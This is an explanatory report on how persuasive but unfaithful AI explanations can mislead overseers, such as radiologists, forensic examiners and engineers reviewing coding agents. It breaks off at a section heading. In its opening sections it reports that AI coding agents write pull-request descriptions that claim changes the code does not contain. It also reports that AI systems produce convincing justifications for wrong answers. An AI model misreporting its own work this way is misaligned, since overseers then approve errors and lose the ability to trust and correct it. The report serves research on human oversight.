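# How convincing but unfaithful explanations can mislead human overseers of AI systems

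## What AI explanations are and how they can convince without being true to the model

An AI explanation is anything presented alongside an AI system's output as the reason for it. It may be a coloured patch over an X-ray, a few sentences of reasoning under a diagnosis, or a coding program's summary of its own changes. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, but this report concerns overseers, who must accept, correct or reject one particular output, usually in limited time. An explanation can convince an overseer that an output is right without describing what produced it, and if the output is wrong, the overseer then accepts an error.

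A radiologist who reads chest X-rays with AI assistance is a typical overseer. The system suggests a finding, such as pneumonia, and adds a heat map over one lung or a sentence about a shadow at the lung's base. The radiologist can see the same image and disagree. A forensic examiner has a similar role when a matching program suggests that a fingerprint or face from a crime scene belongs to a particular person, perhaps with the similar areas coloured in. But the examiner's conclusion may go to court, where people with no training in fingerprints or software have to weigh it.

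A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and corrects itself over many steps with little human input. It submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes with a written description, and the supervising engineer approves or declines it. The changes may span many files. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, call the description the primary channel through which reviewers learn what the agent changed.

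The work that overseers must judge is also getting bigger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people do. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. An agent with a 16-hour time horizon could produce two working days' worth of output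 in much less time, with about an even chance that the result of a task that long is right. METR can score its tasks automatically, but a reviewer in a company often has no such check. Redoing the work by hand would use up the time saved, and reading the model's account of it is much quicker.

People seem to review agents' work only in part. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of the reports that agents write, cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rough judgement, with little full review. Showing reviewers everything does not solve the problem. In user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants missed small but consequential errors when they had a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between. Automatic tests help only with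 the errors they cover. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which the coding agent sometimes delivers a silent defect, which passes the checks before merging and leaves the human as the last safeguard. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests that agents should supply material that makes checking easier, such as a short file on how a data pipeline treated missing values. Such a file would save hours if it were accurate, but confirming its accuracy may require the same checking it was supposed to replace.

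It is hard to measure how often AI explanations are wrong. Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and flagged 1.7% as badly mismatched. They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand, and the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that the code did not contain. The 1.7% comes from a crude score that compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code, the file types it mentions with those the agent changed, and its wording with the type of task. Checked against hand labels, the score missed nearly half of the mismatches, and about a quarter of the requests it flagged were not mismatched. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were close in meaning to their code, slightly closer than human developers' descriptions were to theirs. But a description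 can concern the right piece of code and still be wrong about whether the code works. In Gong and colleagues' data, reviewers merged 115 of the flagged requests, or 28.3%, compared with 80.0% of the others. Some of the flagged mismatches were probably easy to spot, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty change sets and leftover template text.

### How saliency maps work

The coloured overlay on the radiologist's screen is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model. Different methods can produce different maps for the same image and the same answer, because each measures something different.

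Occlusion is the easiest to follow. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of an image and watched what happened to the model's output. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) gives the procedure: slide a grey square across the picture in fixed steps, left to right and top to bottom, and record the change at each stop. If y is the model's score for its answer on the whole image, and y(i,j) is the score with the square at position (i,j), then the map at that position is

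M(i,j) = y − y(i,j).

Suppose the score for pneumonia is 0.90. Covering a corner of the film lowers it to 0.89, and covering the base of the right lung lowers it to 0.35. The corner gets a value of 0.01 and the lung base 0.55, so the lung base is highlighted. The method is slow because the model has to process the image again for every position of the square. It also tests only one patch at a time, so if either of two shadows would be enough for the answer, covering one changes little and both can look unimportant.

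A quicker method uses gradients, which measure how much the score would change if one input number changed very slightly. A single backward pass through a neural network computes the gradients for all its inputs. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made saliency maps from the gradient of the score with respect to the image.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the gradient at a deeper point in the network, and theirs is the method behind many of the heat maps in medical studies. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layer after layer of small filters. Each filter yields a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place in the image. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects and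 the grid still preserves position. First it works out how much each feature map matters to the answer. For feature map k, it takes the gradient of the score y with respect to every cell of the map and averages over all Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j).

Here Aₖ(i,j) is the value of feature map k at cell (i,j), and αₖ is the weight of that map. Then, for each cell, Grad-CAM multiplies the value of every feature map by its weight, adds up the products, and replaces any negative total with zero:

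L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i,j)).

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where the maps have values 4 and 3 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and appears warm. A cell where they have values 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes zero, so it appears cold.

This recipe gives the finished picture several features that are easy to misread. The grid is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Software stretches the grid over the full image and interpolates between cells, so the smooth outline of a warm patch is no more precise than the cells themselves. Display programs also commonly rescale the colours so that the highest cell is always red, which can make a weakly supported answer look as vivid as a strongly supported one. The step that removes negative totals also removes the evidence against the answer, so a radiologist who sees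 a heat map for pneumonia does not see which regions lowered the score for pneumonia. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step partly by noting that the maps locate objects less well without it. That is a reason to expect the warm patch to fall on the right object, but not to expect the map to show everything that moved the score.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes two other methods that are common in experiments. LIME alters parts of the input, observes how the output changes, and marks whole sections of the image as important. Guided backpropagation sends gradients back to the individual pixels but lets only positive ones through, which produces a crisp image of edges. This crispness can make the method look better than it is. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" came out very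 similar to the map for "dog".

### Written explanations and chain of thought

A written explanation gives a model's reasons in ordinary language. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, built a system that writes such explanations for chest X-ray findings. An image network converts the X-ray into a grid of features and predicts a finding. A text generator then receives the features and the predicted finding and writes a sentence or two in support. It learned to do this from passages in real radiology reports that link a finding to evidence such as its location, size and severity.

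The generator writes its sentence after the answer and bases it on that answer, so it writes a justification even when the answer is wrong. It also learned from radiologists' reports about patients, picking up their vocabulary and degrees of certainty along with the content, but those reports contained no information about what led the image network to its prediction. A heat map is at least calculated from the network's own numbers.

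A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its final answer. Because the model generates each word from all the words before it, the steps become part of the input to the answer and can change it. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to describe the source of the answer than a justification written afterwards. It can still omit whatever decided the answer, because the model can also draw on the question itself and a great deal of internal computation. Researchers can test for such omissions.

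*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* notes that agents produce tool calls, their results and running commentary, and that many systems add a summary at the end. The tool calls and results record what the agent did. The commentary and summary are generated text, so an engineer who reads only the summary has no independent evidence of what the tool calls and results show.

### Faithful, convincing, correct and useful

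An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output. It is *convincing* (researchers often say "plausible") if it makes a reader more inclined to accept the output. It is *factually correct* if its statements about the world are true, such as statements about the patient in an explanation of an X-ray. It is *useful* if it helps the overseer make the right decision about the output. Kayser and colleagues distinguish factual correctness from faithfulness and plausibility in much the same terms. An explanation can have some of these properties without the others because each is judged against something different: the model's workings, the reader's reaction, the facts, and the decision.

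Suppose an X-ray system correctly answers "pneumonia" because it has mistaken the edge of a rib for fluid, and its explanation cites fluid at that spot. The explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning but false about the patient. A radiologist who can see that the spot is a rib rejects the correct answer because of the explanation.

Suppose instead that the patient is healthy. The system bases its answer on a label that a portable scanner prints in the corner of its films, but its explanation describes a patchy shadow in the lower right lung, in the wording of a hospital report. The film shows no such shadow, only blood vessels that a tired reader could mistake for one. The explanation is convincing but neither factually correct nor faithful to the system's reasoning, and the radiologist approves the wrong answer. If the explanation for the same answer had described a heart of normal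 size, it would have been factually correct but would not have influenced anyone.

An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful, false and unpersuasive. Suppose the explanation places the pneumonia in the left lung, which is plainly clear, while the system was still responding to the scanner label. The obvious mistake prompts the radiologist to look again and reject the answer. Kayser and colleagues report a real example of this kind of help, in which their AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Expert radiologists had rated its explanations poorly, and clinicians did better with them than with the suggestion alone. In another example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and explanations that the experts had rated highly led clinicians to agree with the error. An explanation can describe an image accurately and still support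 the wrong diagnosis, because the same observations can fit more than one.

Researchers who measure these properties separately get different rankings of explanations. Kares and colleagues randomly gave each of 166 people one of three kinds of saliency map. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Grad-CAM most improved people's ability to judge how well the classifier performed, while guided backpropagation scored best on the mathematical metrics, which include tests of faithfulness.

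### Measuring the effect on the overseer

To find out what an explanation does to decisions, experimenters compare it with a control condition, *prediction only*, in which people see the AI's answer without an explanation. The outcome depends on how often the AI is right and on what the overseer does in each case. Write p for the AI's accuracy, a for the share of right AI answers that the overseer accepts, and r for *error recovery*, the share of wrong AI answers that the overseer rejects and replaces with the right one. Then

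team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r.

*Reliance* is how often the overseer follows the AI's answer, right or wrong, and *overreliance* is how often they follow it when it is wrong. In a yes/no task, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the overreliance rate is 1 − r, where r is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the overseer corrects. With more than two options, the overseer can replace a wrong answer with another wrong one, and r then falls below the share of errors they noticed.

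In a hypothetical yes/no task, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. When overseers see only its prediction, they accept 90% of its right answers and catch half of its errors. When they also see an explanation, they accept 95% of the right answers but catch only a quarter of the errors.

| Out of 100 cases | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, overseer accepts | 72 | 76 |
| AI right, overseer rejects | 8 | 4 |
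| AI wrong, overseer corrects | 10 | 5 |
| AI wrong, overseer accepts | 10 | 15 |
| **Team accuracy** | **82%** | **81%** |
| **Reliance** | **82%** | **91%** |

With the explanation, reliance has gone up by nine points and the overseers catch half as many errors as before. Team accuracy has barely changed, so a study that reported only team accuracy would not show either effect.

The explanation's effect on team accuracy also depends heavily on p, the accuracy of the AI in the experiment. Suppose the overseers behave exactly as in the table and only p changes. At 70%, the figure Kayser and colleagues chose, the explanation lowers team accuracy from 78% to 74%. At 95%, it raises team accuracy from 88% to 91.5%. Overseers who see the explanation catch the same small fraction of errors in both cases, but when errors are rare, the accuracy lost on them is smaller than the accuracy gained on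 right answers. At 95%, the AI alone would also be more accurate than either team. An institution that keeps a human in the loop at that level presumably does so to catch rare, grave mistakes, so r matters more to it than average accuracy. Real overseers would probably adjust to a better AI, which would change a and r, and this is another reason to report them separately.

Researchers usually want overseers to have *calibrated trust*, which means trusting the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong, and by the right amount. In the table, overseers who see only the prediction accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. Overseers who also see the explanation accept 95% and 75%, a gap of 20 points. The explanation makes them more trusting and also less discerning, which are separate failures with different remedies.

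Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two kinds of loss that arise when people rely on an AI. They measure reliance only in cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI. They then compare three scores. R is the best score anyone could reach by choosing, case by case, between the person's answer and the AI's. Rᵐ is the best score for someone who follows the AI as often as the person does but picks the occasions perfectly. B is the person's actual score. The difference between R and Rᵐ is *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The difference between Rᵐ and B is *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. They divide both losses by Δ, the amount by which R exceeds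 the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI and never following it.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no cases, the AI is right in 60 of them, and the files contain enough information to settle every case. A perfect judge would score 100. The person follows the AI in 70 cases and is right in 45 of them, then overrules it in the other 30 and is right in 15, for a score of 60. Someone who also followed the AI 70 times but chose the best cases to do so would have accepted all 60 of its right answers and only 10 wrong ones, scoring 90. The person therefore loses 10 points by following the AI too often and 30 by following it in the wrong cases. Always following the AI would have scored 60, so Δ, the gap between that score and a perfect one, is 40. Dividing each loss by Δ gives a reliance loss of 0.25 and a discrimination loss of 0.75.

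In a well-known experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Explanations improved performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, with no clear gain overall. The experimenters suspected that people were relying on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues applied the split to the same data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. On those figures, a general warning to trust the AI less would have barely helped. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, and the explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

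## Three views of what explanations do for a human overseer

Researchers disagree about why explanations so often fail to help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Some think explanations mainly persuade, and that overseers need good evidence of the system's accuracy instead. Others think an explanation helps when checking it takes less work than solving the problem, and that experimenters have mostly studied tasks where checking saves no work. Police researchers and European lawmakers, among others, want even imperfect explanations, because people have to find faults in AI systems and contest decisions based on those systems.

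### Explanations as persuasion

Several critics who hold the persuasion view write about medicine. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam titled their 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* "The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care". Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned in "Beware explanations from AI in health care" (*Science*, 2021) that the benefits of explainable AI "are not what they appear".

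Babic and colleagues object to using a separate procedure to explain an answer after it has come from a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow. In Health Exec's news report *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they argue that the black box remains the basis for decisions because it is usually the most accurate model available. The explanation, they say, reveals little or nothing about the black box's logic but gives readers "the false impression that we understand it better". Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding" and the supposed advantage of explainable AI "fool's gold".

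Kayser and colleagues' X-ray system generates justifications even for its wrong findings. When it answers "pneumonia", its justification gives a radiologist a reason to believe the diagnosis, which the radiologist can easily mistake for the reason the system gave that answer.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) raises a similar concern about oncology. Developers often use explanations to restore confidence when a model is given unfamiliar data or works less well for some groups of patients. But the explanations are unstable, the methods are inconsistent, their fidelity to the model is limited, and few have had enough clinical validation. According to the article, many techniques may introduce "additional layers of interpretive uncertainty", so a doctor who already doubts the model's answer may have to doubt its explanation too.

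Even an explanation that describes the model accurately can mislead. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), a review of the arguments about clinical decision support, notes that such explanations rest on correlations, which clinicians may read as causes. Suppose a model predicts a complication partly from a raised blood value. If the explanation names that value, a doctor may try to lower it, although it could be a harmless by-product of the disease. The review also reports that some critics would rely on validation instead of explanations. They argue that clinicians care more about getting useful information from a trustworthy source than about knowing how the source produced it, so a system that has proved accurate in validation does not need to explain its predictions.

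Some simple probability makes the persuasion argument more exact. The odds that an answer is right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. If an AI is right 80% of the time, the odds before anyone reads an explanation are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the overseer has read a convincing one:

odds after = odds before × P(convincing explanation | right answer) / P(convincing explanation | wrong answer).

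The two probabilities are the share of right answers, and the share of wrong answers, that come with an explanation the overseer finds convincing. Suppose these shares are 90% and 60%. Their ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise from 4:1 to 6:1, which justifies raising the overseer's confidence from 80% to about 86%. If both shares were 90%, the ratio would be 1 and the overseer should stay at 80%, however good the explanation sounds. Justifying 95% confidence would take odds of 19:1, and so a ratio of 4.75. With the share for right answers still at 90%, no more than about 19% of wrong answers could come with a convincing explanation.

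Over 100 answers, the 90% and 60% rates work out as follows.

| Out of 100 answers | Convincing explanation | Unconvincing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 8 |
| AI wrong | 12 | 8 |
| **Share of answers that are right** | **86%** | **50%** |

Most of the useful information is in the right-hand column. An overseer who would have accepted an answer at 80% will also accept it at 86%, so a convincing explanation does not change the decision. An unconvincing one lowers the chance that the answer is right to 50%, which is a good reason to look again. By rechecking those 16 answers, the overseer could catch 8 of the 20 errors, but would accept the other 12 with more confidence than before.

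In the table, justified confidence still averages 80% over all 100 answers, because the rise to 86% in 84 cases balances the fall to 50% in the other 16. So if overseers start with the right level of confidence and explanations make them more confident on average, at least part of the increase is unjustified.

In practice, overseers do not know the two rates, and they have already seen some of the evidence. A radiologist who has already taken a shadow into account learns little from an explanation that points to it. Counting the shadow twice would raise their confidence without new evidence.

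The arithmetic does not show how large the ratio is. To show that explanations mainly persuade, the critics need evidence that the ratio is close to 1 in real systems, or that readers respond as if it were much higher than it is. Babic and colleagues' argument about black boxes applies more directly to explanations that come after the answer than to a chain of thought, which can affect the answer.

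### Explanations as a cheaper check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, draw a narrower conclusion from the same disappointing experiments. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify whether the AI's answer is correct. They define success as *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The standard is this strict because anything that makes people defer to a much more accurate AI will improve their results, including an explanation they trust blindly.

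Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Suppose a person has to say whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes. With only that answer, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether the line goes through a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take a very long time, but checking one only requires looking at each connection.

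The type of explanation matters less than whether a reader can use it to check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld give two examples in which the AI highlights passages of text. In one, it answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted source, which a reader can check in seconds. In the other, it wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. That praise may well have led the model to its label. But the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, and a reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to save them.

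The review is an example of what Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong", an error the AI makes for a credible reason. They think such errors are common, so explanations rarely make a mistake obvious. Even an obviously bad explanation is of limited help, because the answer may still be right. The overseer may reject a correct answer, and an overseer who doesn't still has to solve the problem from scratch.

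Many explanations can be checked in one direction only. A drawn route that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no valid route. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, in which the AI must find the exit with the shortest route from the start. If the AI draws the shortest route to its chosen exit, the reader can confirm that the route is valid but not that the other two are longer. They conjecture that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would. An X-ray explanation usually resembles the single route. It gives evidence for pneumonia that a radiologist can look for on the film, but it does not compare pneumonia with the other conditions that could cause the same shadow.

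When a check does work, the gain can be large. In the formula for team accuracy, p·a + (1 − p)·r, a perfect check makes a equal to 1, because the overseer accepts every right answer. Error recovery, r, becomes the overseer's own accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the person solves 60% of the remaining cases, the team scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%, well above either alone. Fok and Weld show that even a poor AI can help in this way. If it is right in only 10% of cases, someone who is 80% accurate alone can reach 82% by accepting its right answers and solving the rest.

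How strongly an explanation supports an answer also depends on how carefully the reader checks it. A reader who does not check the reasoning may find false reasoning as convincing as true reasoning, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. If careful checking leaves 90% of right answers but only 5% of wrong ones with a convincing explanation, the ratio is 18. An overseer who was 80% confident in an answer can then justifiably be almost 99% confident if the explanation is still convincing after checking.

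To support their theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from published studies. They judged that the explanation made verification possible in five of these, including a maze task and a trivia quiz, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the 24 where they judged that it did not, 21 showed no complementary performance. Two of the 21 come from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021), which found no conclusive benefit from explanations over predictions alone. In the other three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people reached complementary performance with explanations, but also with only the AI's answer and its confidence score. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so the table is weaker evidence than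 a prediction made in advance.

Faithfulness matters little in this theory, at least for a single decision. Fok and Weld point out that people often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. A listener can use that justification to check the answer, even though it does not describe how the person reached it. A full list of the weights in a large linear model would be faithful, but nobody could use it to verify a prediction. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or learn over time what it is good at.

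Fok and Weld also criticise the usual way of scoring overseers. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is clearly sensible when the person is unsure, but researchers record overreliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. They would instead judge the person's strategy by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person knew. Overreliance rates are still useful because an institution needs to know how many errors its overseers let through, but a high rate does not prove that the overseers were careless.

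#### Why people skip the check

An easy check helps only if people carry it out. Researchers have often blamed overreliance on cognitive biases such as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat it as a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. People weigh the effort of each option against its likely benefit and take the one that seems most worthwhile. In the researchers' example, people rarely send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would have serious consequences.

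As a simplified example, suppose an overseer thinks a right answer is worth ten minutes of effort, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking its explanation would raise accuracy to 98%. The check adds 18 percentage points, which is worth 1.8 minutes, so the overseer will do a check that takes 20 seconds but skip one that takes three minutes. If a right answer is worth an hour, the same gain is worth almost 11 minutes, and the three-minute check becomes worthwhile.

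This account may explain why many experiments found no benefit from explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that researchers had mostly chosen tasks in which checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. In a reading-comprehension test, for example, reading the AI's argument takes roughly as much effort as reading the passage. When people estimate the calories in a photographed meal, checking the AI's list of ingredients means estimating the calories in each one. Such explanations save no effort, so people have no new reason to engage with them.

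On this view, explanations should reduce overreliance more, compared with showing only the AI's prediction, when the task is harder and when the explanations are easier to read. People should also check more when a right answer pays more. To vary the reading effort, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed the same route through a maze either as a highlighted line or as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which the reader has to convert into a path before looking for walls.

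In their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", told participants they could reject them, avoided giving the AI human features, and did not say how accurate it was. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so a careful check would always expose the error. These choices suit a test of effort, but they leave out much of what worries critics of persuasive explanations.

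In the calculation above, persuasion would change the overseer's estimate of the AI's accuracy. Suppose a fluent explanation convinces the overseer that the AI is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is still 80%. Checking now seems to add only three percentage points, worth 18 seconds, so the overseer skips even the 20-second check. An explanation can therefore make checking easier while making it seem unnecessary. A real improvement in the AI has a similar effect. If the AI is right 97% of the time, a check that raises accuracy to 98% is worth only six seconds to this overseer, even if the hospital employs the overseer to catch the last few errors.

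The bigger limitation is that few important decisions resemble mazes. Fok and Weld say that in most tasks researchers study, including medical ones, explanations do not allow verification. In some cases no explanation could. For example, nobody can verify a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

An overseer also needs knowledge to verify an answer. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into groups, where a member with the right answer can persuade the others only if the others know enough to recognise that it is correct. When a program colours in the matching ridges of two fingerprints, a fingerprint examiner may know enough to check the match, but a juror who sees the same picture probably does not.

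Explanations are easier to check in software. Suppose a coding agent reports that a function crashed on an empty list, and supplies a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The supervising engineer can run the test in seconds and confirm that the agent fixed that crash. But the test doesn't show whether the change broke anything else.

### Explanations for accountability and finding faults

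Developers also use explanations to find out why a system fails, and people affected by a decision may use them to challenge it. Fok and Weld exclude such uses from their argument, and think explanations may be more helpful there than in individual decisions.

Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* that doing without explanations is riskier for police than using and improving them. They work at the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU's agency for police cooperation, and want police forces to adopt such technology faster. They admit that no known method is guaranteed to fully reflect how a model works. But AI output informs more and more decisions, and a suggestion can strongly influence an officer even when the officer formally decides. Without explanations, they say, a growing number of those decisions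 would rest on unexplained outputs.

One reason Zocholl and colleagues give for using explanations is that they help people find faults. In one example, an image classifier mistook a banana for a handgun, and developers could use a heat map to investigate which part of the picture led to the error. In a hypothetical example, a system learns to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, from a collection in which the fakes happen to differ from the real photographs in size and file format. The system could score very well on that collection by relying on those differences, then fail on images from elsewhere. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. Zocholl and colleagues argue that a single explanation can reveal a bias that a person would miss even after inspecting every training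 image.

The other main reason is the right to appeal. Zocholl and colleagues consider a camera system that flags wanted people so that officers can check their identity. A fugitive it correctly flags gains little from an explanation, and someone it correctly ignores has no reason to ask for one. A person it wrongly flags has the most to gain, because they need to know why the officers stopped them. An explanation could be valuable to that person even if it did not help the officer decide.

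Zocholl and colleagues share some of the critics' concerns. They note that a correct-sounding text or an impressive image may lead an overseer to accept an explanation without question, and that people more readily accept explanations that match what they already believe. They also ran four explanation methods on the same model, image and answer and got four clearly different heat maps. They see no theoretical solution to such disagreements. In practice, people combine several methods or choose one for its mathematical properties or out of personal preference. If a heat map highlights something meaningless, the model, the explanation method or both may be at fault.

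*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) replies to experts who doubt the reliability of explainable AI techniques and object to including them in guidelines and standards. Supporters do not all want the same thing from explanations. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026) warns that doctors may see AI as a black box, which limits trust and slows adoption. This is a weaker argument for explanations than the one from accountability, because more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. The same review defines accountability as the ability to trace each decision to a specific version of the model. A hospital could do that with good records and no explanations, but to contest a decision, a patient would also need to know the reasons for it.

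#### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives legal force to some of these arguments. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which face the strictest rules short of a ban. As Zocholl and colleagues explain, it requires that the person overseeing such a system be able to interpret its output correctly, for example by using available interpretation tools. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

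*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, points out that the EU's older data-protection rule on automated decisions covers only decisions without human involvement, while Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision. But the older rule can still apply when a person is minimally involved. Zocholl and colleagues cite a ruling by the European Court of Justice, case C-634/21, under which the law treats AI suggestions as automated decisions if human input is minimal. An overseer who approves any suggestion that comes with a good explanation may provide little more than minimal input.

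As of December 2026, the oversight rule in Article 14 does not yet apply. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which delayed the main rules for high-risk systems. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 14 is in Section 2. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, these sections apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, which include many police uses. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Some systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030.

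It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains the article, so on a plain reading the article has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU delayed the provisions that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk. It is therefore uncertain how much a wrongly flagged person can demand before December 2027.

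These provisions also don't settle what makes an explanation good enough. "Clear and meaningful" describes how an explanation should serve its reader, and an organisation might explain the AI's role in a decision without describing what happened inside the model. Zocholl and colleagues note that the Act sets no specific technical requirements for explanations. Official standards could supply them, but the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

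The lack of a test for faithfulness seriously weakens the case for accountability. Suppose a camera system flags an innocent traveller because of the lighting, but the explanation refers to the shape of the traveller's jaw. The traveller will appeal on the wrong grounds, and a developer who receives the same explanation will look for the fault in the wrong place. An overseer can use an unfaithful explanation for a single decision if the explanation is easy to check, but someone who wants to contest or repair the system needs to know what it actually did.

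Zocholl and colleagues claim that going without explanations is the greater risk, and they offer reasons but no measurements. Institutions could also give explanations to only some people. A police force could supply them to auditors and to people who appeal, but show the officer on duty only the prediction and its known error rate. That would meet some of the demands of accountability without letting the explanation sway the officer. It would be a poor choice if the officer could quickly check the explanation.

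### What divides the three views

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate. The case for accountability depends heavily on whether explanations are faithful, since auditors and people appealing a decision have little use for a reason that played no part in the output. Fok and Weld's theory mostly doesn't need explanations to be faithful in a single decision, but it does require that people decide better with explanations they can check than with the prediction alone. If explanations instead make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, the critics who call them persuasion have the stronger case.

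Expertise might make overseers either less or more likely to be misled. A radiologist can check an explanation against the film, which a juror could not do, but a radiologist also works quickly and has expectations that a well-phrased explanation can confirm. Separately, a heat map or a coloured fingerprint might persuade people merely by looking scientific, whatever it shows.

How developers produce explanations also matters. If they train or select them to win approval, a larger share of right answers will come with convincing explanations, but so may a larger share of wrong ones. If both shares reached 100%, the ratio in the odds formula would be 1, and a convincing explanation would carry no information about whether the answer was right. The practical question is whether training, different explanations or a different order of work can help overseers catch more wrong answers without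 rejecting more right ones.

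## Do explanations show what the model used?

A trained neural network works by arithmetic on millions of numbers, and nobody can simply read its reasons from them. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the model, the image or the question and checking whether the explanation changes as a faithful one would. In these tests, some popular saliency maps hardly depend on the model. For other maps, and for language models' chains of thought, results vary widely with the task and the test.

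### Scrambling the model

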